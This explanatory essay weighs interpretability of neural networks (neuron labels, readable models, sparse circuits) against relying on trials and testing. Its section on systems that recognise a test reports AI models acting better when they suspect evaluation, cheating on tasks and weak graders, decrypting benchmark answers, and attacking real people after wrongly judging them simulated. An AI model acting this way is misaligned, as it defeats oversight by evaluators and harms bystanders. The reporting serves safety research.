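This is good evidence about one family of image networks. Language models are a harder case, and his figures for them come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's activation in such a model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

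People can disagree about what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and counts the result as one job with offshoots, though a stricter judge might count two. He accepts that the percentage changes with such choices and with how many weak activations are included, and he advises against relying on the exact number.

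### Independent checks

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports him on the main point. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model, for instance, activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

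Other evidence suggests that some neurons really are mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the features that transcoders, another kind of untangling network, extract from a model. Many of those features match single neurons, which favours Cammarata. But when Google's Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons respond in one layer and none is dedicated to the colour. The transcoder combines two to four neurons to get a clean "red" feature. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence, since it concerns one word in one model.

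Superposition may also occur in the residual stream, the running total through which a language model's layers communicate and to which each neuron adds its contribution. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in that stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, one can often say what a neuron contributes, but the total that later layers receive is still hard to separate into its parts.

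### Agents that read neurons

Even if every neuron in a network were perfectly readable, the network would be too large for people to read. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons. At ten minutes each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 137 years to read them all.

Cammarata suggests giving the work to AI agents, which can propose explanations and run experiments to test them on a huge scale. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put this into practice in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They have agents write a short description of a neuron and then test how well such descriptions predict when the neuron will fire. This could narrow the gap between building and explaining. Training a network became practical because computers took over setting the parameters, and agents might make reading them practical in the same way.

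One worry is that this uses one opaque system to explain another. The tests partly address this worry, because anyone can compare a predicted activation with the real one without trusting the agent that wrote the description. But an explanation can score well and still be wrong, like the imagined physiologist's theory of the robot. For example, an automated description of what activates the "John" neuron in a language model does not mention John, so it leaves out the neuron's main effect. Shone and Dunlap also list an older finding that explanations of a neuron can change with the set of texts used to produce them.

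AI agents can also speed up building, so they will narrow the gap only if they help people explain systems more than they help people build them. The number of neurons they label is not enough to show whether they meet that condition.

### The replies

MIT Technology Review also collected objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda objects that Cammarata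 stretches the word "readable" too far.

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said his results were not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results on language models, which Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published on 10 November.

That paper and Shone and Dunlap's experiments give the hypothesis some support, but they do less to answer the second half of Potts's complaint. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical safety work of the kind that Nanda's team favours. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders. Neurons did help auditors find behaviours hidden in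 altered models, and they needed no extra training.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata's figure is the share of parts that have a recognisable job, while Hilton's is how much people understand of how the whole system works. Someone could know what every part does without knowing why the system made a particular decision.

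### From labels to a decision

Suppose someone labels node A in the lender's small network "ability to repay" and node B "penalty that a high income switches off". Both labels are reasonable, and together they cover every middle node, but they don't explain the refusal. Node A added 1.2 to the applicant's result and node B subtracted 1.2, so the two cancelled out and the constant of −0.3 determined the result. Finding this out requires the activations and weights as well as the labels, though with only two nodes the arithmetic is quick.

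In a large model, far more nodes are involved. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons one model needs by keeping only the most active ones for each token and switching off the rest. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons they considered in each layer (about 8 per cent) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. An explanation with 286,000 steps would be too long for anyone to follow, even if each step were clear.

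That number probably overstates what a good explanation of one output would need. The test keeps the most active neurons, which are not necessarily the ones that affect the answer. Some behaviours depend on very few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons, in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the predictions drastically. Those layers contain about 86,000 neurons, and switching off all of them except these six and four that are always active left the predictions almost the same, although the other 26 layers ran as normal.

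Choosing a word after "an" follows a simple rule of English, but deciding whether to recommend a loan may draw on many interacting facts. Shone and Dunlap found that even making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons mostly represented related concepts. Someone explaining a decision would therefore have recognisable concepts to work with, but would still have to show how they combined to produce the answer. Attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features behind one output, are an attempt to show this.

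Optimists can say that labels turn this into ordinary scientific work, which agents can do in bulk. Their critics think that most of the difficulty lies in the combinations. The labels also may not hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A label based on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompt that causes the harm.

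One way to test the optimists' case would be to give someone the labels, activations and main connections behind a refused loan. That person would have to predict, before anyone reran the model, whether removing the missed payment would reverse the decision.

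## The view that important decisions should use models people can read

Anyone could pass that test with the lender's first model, the points score, by adding up a few numbers. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use models like this for important decisions and to stop trying to explain opaque ones. On this view, developers create much of the gap between building a model and explaining it when they choose what kind of model to build.

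### An explanation that must sometimes be wrong

A common way to explain an opaque model is to fit a second, simpler model to its outputs. Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if the simpler model matched the opaque one completely, nobody would need the opaque one. So if there is any reason to keep the opaque model, the simpler one must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

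A second model built to explain the first can mislead even when their predictions agree almost perfectly. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well by using race. A man could then be told that he counts as high-risk because he is black, although the first model never used race.

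This argument succeeds against imitations of a whole model, but not against true statements about what would have changed one decision. Rudin separately objects that such statements don't help someone combine a model's output with facts outside the database. A judge who can read every item in a points-based score can see whether it already counts the seriousness of the crime.

Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, because the builder has to find a model that is both accurate and simple. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by hand. Choosing a readable model therefore means doing much of the work of explaining while building it, which she thinks costs less than using a flawed model. She suggests that governments could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists.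 A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate readable ones are.

### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist for many problems because many different models can often fit the same data well. Of two borrowers with the same income, payment record and time in their jobs, one may repay and the other default, and no model that uses only those facts can predict both outcomes correctly. Models that disagree about individual applicants can therefore have almost the same overall accuracy. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

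Suppose the best opaque model correctly predicts the outcomes of 86 of every 100 past loans, and the lender would accept 85. A scoring system that uses three facts about each loan, with whole-number weights from −10 to 10, has 21³ = 9,261 possible sets of weights. If very different models can all reach 85, at least one of these sets has a fair chance of reaching it too.

Rudin's evidence is that different methods often perform about equally well on the same data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. She reports that readable models did just as well as opaque ones, and one she helped create won a prize. She also describes three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts.

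Under this argument, a readable model is likely but not guaranteed. The argument also depends on how accurate the best available model is. Rudin suggested comparing readable models with boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. If somebody invents a more accurate opaque method, a points score that was close to the best may no longer be.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models began in the mid-1990s, when a US project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a method based on a weighted sum. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a model assigns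 a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would give 0.5.

Another method in the project learned rules in plain language. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana's own account, describes how it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors told the team that the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that the hospital usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care that explained their lower death rate.

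The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without that variable, but nobody knew what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

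Caruana and colleagues write of the asthma rule that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", while Caruana's 2017 slides use "probably". "Probably" seems the better word, since the claim is inferred from the networks having learned from the same kind of records and fitted them better. Researchers could easily have tested it by running a network on the same patient with and without asthma, but they would first have had to suspect asthma. People who read the rule could see the problem without looking for it.

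In 2015, Caruana's group returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a generalised additive model. This type of model has a graph for each variable showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and it adds these amounts together. The group's model had 46 of these graphs and ten more for pairs of variables. It scored 0.857. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data, so the readable model roughly equalled them.

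The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but a doctor could correct this by deleting or redrawing one graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the group suspected the same cause. Whether such a pattern is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) notes that the uncorrected model is good for a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care.

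### What readability costs on tables

The pneumonia records form a table, with a row for each patient and a column for each fact. On data like this, readable models are often almost as accurate as opaque ones. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models on predicting a quantity from small tables. The best readable model, an explainable boosting machine closely related to the pneumonia model, had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque method based on decision trees, at 3.30. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, came first at 1.63. It also helped the readable model by identifying which combinations of variables to include.

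Ranks don't show how far apart the models are, but *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an idea of TabPFN's lead over XGBoost, reporting average scores of 0.854 and 0.828 across 49 tables. Other research favours Rudin more clearly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against the supposed conflict between accuracy and readability. Its own comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 tables found that methods designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train.

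Since Rudin wrote, opaque models have moved ahead at the top of accuracy rankings for data in tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) included an explainable boosting machine when they launched *TabArena*, a public ranking based on 51 tables. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, every method in the top ten was either a pre-trained network or a system that automatically tunes and combines models. A bank that wants the highest accuracy on a table may therefore have to give up readability, though the gain may be small.

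Readable models lose more accuracy when many variables interact. In the lender's network, an extra year in the job helped a rich applicant and hurt a poorer one, which a single graph for years in the job cannot show. A graph that combines the two variables can show it, but patterns that involve many variables at once don't fit this format. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy on data where such patterns dominate, but remain competitive on tables generally, particularly small ones.

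Some customers will give up accuracy for a model they can read. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered a large insurance company a choice between an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that the company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

### Images and language

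Each column in a table of loan data has a meaning before training starts, but a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of pixel weights would be useless as an explanation. Simple readable models also do much worse than deep networks on pictures and text. Researchers have therefore tried to build readable parts into the networks themselves.

Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with typical parts from the training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to reach its classification, so they are part of the actual calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, but harder to train. A viewer can see which parts matched, though not how the network measured their similarity.

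Another approach trains a network to give a sufficient reason with every answer, meaning a set of inputs that determines the answer whatever the other inputs are. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, built networks that mark the inputs they need while making a prediction. The training procedure keeps the marked inputs, changes the others and runs the network again. It penalises the network for changing its answer and for marking too many inputs.

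On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network marked an average of 0.46 per cent of the image as its reason, and did so almost instantly. Methods that searched for a reason after training took about two to four minutes per picture. But accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points, and an attack that slightly altered the rest of the image changed the answer in about a fifth of cases. With text, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the reasons contained between 29 and 54 per cent of the input on average. Training took at least twice as much computing as usual. These networks avoid the hard search for the smallest sufficient reason by giving up any guarantee that their reasons are the smallest, or even sufficient. They also don't explain how the network turns its input into an answer.

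### Networks with most connections removed

OpenAI has tried to make the mechanism readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

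The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation is due to end, a later component copies the second neuron's value from the position where the first neuron was active, and this value determines the closing mark.

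Another circuit detects whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. It did, both in this network and in dense networks of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a much harder test for an explanation than sounding right.

Building the sparse models took more resources than interpreting them, since each circuit took roughly one researcher-day to interpret by hand. The models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading systems. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

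They hope instead to use sparse models to understand dense ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, unlike weights in dense models.

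### Readable but misleading

A readable model can still mislead people who don't know how the data was recorded. In the pneumonia model, the graph for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The graph accurately shows what the model does, but a reader could easily draw the false conclusion that differences in this range don't matter medically. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

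The Rashomon set also creates a problem for those who cite it in support of readable models, because if many such models fit the data equally well, they may give different impressions of what matters. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different ways of training additive models revealed different insights. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) makes a similar point about forecasts of demand for shared bicycles, where models with similar accuracy can have very different graphs. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant how its chosen score works, but an equally accurate score might have led to a different reason for refusal or to approval of the loan.

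Even a model with a simple form can have too many parts for a person to follow. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues find such a model easier to read when the graphs are sorted by importance, but nobody could keep all 56 in mind while deciding about a patient.

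This matters less when experts review a model in advance, because they can examine one part at a time. The doctors in the pneumonia project did this when they discussed the asthma rule at a meeting. A loan officer deciding one application after another will usually have less time to notice that a graph is wrong.

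## The view that a well-tested system need not be explained

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Rudin wants doctors to be able to read the models they use, but Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2019 essay against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors already rely on many treatments that nobody can explain. London's examples were aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium, which has steadied patients' moods for half a century for reasons that remain uncertain. Medicine relies on trials to find out whether a treatment works, and London thinks hospitals should judge AI systems the same way.

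He also argues that trusting explanations too much can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene to try to prevent it. They developed the disease and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the organisers stopped the trial early.

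If an opaque system misses fewer cancers than an interpretable one, a hospital that insists on the interpretable one will leave more patients undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. A more accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But a trial can measure the effect of doctors ignoring a system if it counts how many patients recover, not just how many scans the system reads correctly.

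Like Caruana, London thinks the asthma rule was a mistake for some purposes but not for others. He therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which someone has shown it works. In his view, developers should test it on data from several settings and compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals should then keep checking it in use.

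This standard is much stricter than a good score on old records, which is what the pneumonia networks had. Testing alone would have revealed the harm to asthma patients only if a hospital had acted on the predictions and put those patients at risk. Even then, a good average across all patients could have hidden the extra deaths unless someone had counted asthma patients separately. The doctors who read the rule found the problem without endangering anyone. So explanations can help even someone who trusts only trials, by suggesting what to test.

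### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90 per cent of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. At those rates, a ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients.

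No such AI surgeon exists. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* reports that experienced human surgeons still vastly outperform current AI. Hinton has been too optimistic about medical AI before, and according to The Decoder he now admits he was too quick to say it would replace radiologists. His question is still fair, because it is about what a patient should do if the cure rates were as he describes.

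In practice, someone would have to measure those rates in a trial. If each surgeon had treated only 100 patients, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be almost ten points, so chance could nearly account for it. With 1,000 patients each, the margin would be about three points. The trial would also have to assign patients at random, because a surgeon who takes the easier cases will cure more people. Both rates are also averages, but a patient with a rare tumour needs to know how the AI surgeon performs on tumours like hers, and the trial may have included very few.

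### Checking many decisions

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, made a similar case for testing in a talk in Sydney in June 2017. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google’s research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), he imagined a lender refusing him a loan and telling him he had too little collateral. He could not tell from this explanation whether that was the real reason or whether the lender disliked his skin colour, but someone who looked at the lender's decisions in a wide variety of cases could detect any such bias.

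Suppose a lender gives insufficient collateral as the reason in every refusal letter, and each letter is plausible by itself. An auditor compares applicants with similar collateral, income and payment records and finds that the lender approves 80 per cent of one ethnic group and 60 per cent of another, which no single letter could have revealed. Norvig also suggested changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes, which anyone with access to the system can do.

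These checks don't necessarily reveal the cause of a difference. In Communications of the ACM's *AI, Explain Yourself*, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University describes a medical system that might seem to treat race as an important predictor only because patients of different races go to hospitals with different procedures. Changing one input at a time also works only if the tester thinks of the right input. Norvig said that explanations were good to have but not enough.

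### The comparison with people

Norvig's other argument was that people are bad at explaining their decisions too. They often decide first and, when asked, come up with an explanation that may not be true. The best-known evidence for this is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost all said no.

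Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes it, not by observing their own thinking. A shopper who believes that people choose stockings for their quality will say that she did too. Her answer is plausible but not faithful, like Claude's claim that it had carried the one. The experiment doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, whereas a loan officer who has just applied a written limit on missed payments can probably report that reason correctly.

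People find it hardest to explain some of the things they do best. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that a network trained on pictures of cats develops something like a "gut instinct". People may say they recognised a cat by its pointy ears, but he thinks this doesn't explain how they did it. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton makes the same point about reading a written number, which people and networks can both do but neither can explain.

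John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold AI to a double standard. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a sentencing decision, and no person could. Judges instead explain what they believed and what they were trying to achieve, and Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for AI systems.

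But there are good reasons to treat people and machines differently. People can answer questions about their decisions. Doshi-Velez says that for all the complexity of human thinking, "we are able to explain things to each other". If a loan officer refuses an application because of a missed payment, the applicant can point to someone with the same record who got a loan. The officer then has to find a relevant difference or reconsider. This exchange can expose a bad decision even if the officer's first explanation was false. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, but its answers may have little to do with the process that produced the decision.

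People also share a common psychology, so an examiner can learn a lot from a short test. A driving examiner who watches a learner for less than an hour can assume that the learner will recognise a pedestrian in a strange hat. A network's failures are much harder to predict. Few people would have expected a paper label to make CLIP misclassify an apple. A machine therefore needs far more testing than a person before anyone can trust it with the same job.

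The number of copies matters too. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants at one branch, and the officer at the next branch may decide differently. If every branch uses the same network, they all make the same mistake about the same kind of applicant. But the lender can also test every copy by testing one, and fix every copy by repairing one and updating the rest, which nobody can do with loan officers.

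These differences justify testing machines more thoroughly than people, which London also wants, but not demanding a full account of how a machine reaches its decisions, since loan officers don't give one either.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

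(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and a worse system has a smaller chance. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

When a system has had no failures in testing, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

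Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the use. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston runs all of its 50,000 screening mammograms a year through a deep-learning model. At that rate, the model would fail 50 times a year at that hospital alone.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If 3,000 scans came from 300 patients with ten scans each, they would be weaker evidence than scans from 3,000 different patients, because a system that misreads one of a patient's scans is more likely to misread the others.

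More importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 scans came from women with breast implants, 30 clean results would show only that the failure rate for such women is below about 1 in 10. The trial sets no limit for groups it left out. The result is also a poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately looks for inputs that cause a failure, because those inputs are not a random sample. Testers can reduce this problem by collecting results from actual use, as Waymo does for its driverless cars, but by then the failures affect real people.

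Knowing the mechanism can help predict how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Gao and colleagues used a circuit in their network to predict that a very long list would make it miscount brackets, and then confirmed it. Someone testing the network on ordinary code might never have tried a list that long.

### Systems that recognise a test

This view assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution fully only during the test. Engineers had programmed that deception, but the worry about the most capable language models is that they may come to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour without anyone having programmed them to.

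By late 2026 this had become the main objection to relying on tests of such models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure and notes that it comes from a single test.

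A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it or, if it does believe it, without behaving differently. But Anthropic has said that the frequent suspicion of being tested in one of its models makes that model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Reading what a model writes will not reveal every case, since Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Mythos 5, noted that it did not always put such awareness into words.

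Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined each test transcript and a judge scored the findings. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice. For three other recent models, the figures were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour gets better or worse.

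A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour, the model cheated in only 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

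Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 per cent of attempts across a larger set of such traps, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, anyone who looked only at the traps would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than it was.

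More trials would not correct this error. If a model behaves well only when a task looks to it like a test, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate only for tasks that look that way. Recognising a test can also distort measures of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research test and decrypted the test's answers.

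Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real targets for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to use software tampering to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. If a model recognises a test, a fail is therefore still informative, but a pass is less reassuring.

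Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Either cause could produce good results, so the results alone cannot settle the matter. Researchers would have to change whether a model believes it is in a test and see if its behaviour changes, or examine what happens inside it. A model that behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is in a test has what cheema calls evaluation invariance. Testers could rely on such a model even if it recognised every test, but they would first have to establish that it was invariant.

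### Systems that cannot tell a trial from use

The lender's small network cannot distinguish a test from real use. It receives three numbers, and for the refused applicant it produces −0.3 whether an examiner or a loan officer types them in. A scan reader that receives only an image cannot make the distinction either, if the trial uses the same scanners and the same kinds of patients as the hospital's daily work. The reader may still do worse when the hospital buys a new scanner, but that is the ordinary problem of untested conditions, which regular checks can detect. A language model working as an agent, however, receives instructions, files and messages, any of which may suggest that the situation is artificial.

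London's argument is therefore much stronger for systems that read scans than for agents, and stronger still when a doctor makes the final decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. At Massachusetts General, the model's result goes to a radiologist, who can look at the mammogram and disagree.

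## What building and explaining cost when both are measured

A hospital or lender has a better case for doing without explanations if explaining an AI system's decisions costs far more than building the system. Researchers have published enough about a few networks to compare the two costs.

### A network that adds on a clock

The simplest comparison involves a network so small that researchers have worked out almost all of its mechanism. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network had about 226,000 parameters and learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through these examples, it could also add nearly all the remaining pairs.

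Training such a network takes little computing time. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication, reports that a full run of 40,000 passes takes about 21 minutes on one data-centre chip, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor.

The network does not add the way people do. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds numbers by adding angles. At frequency 14, for example, counting up by one turns the hand through 14/113 of a circle. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by how closely its angle matches the angle of *a* + *b*:

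score of *c* = cos(2π × 14 × (*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

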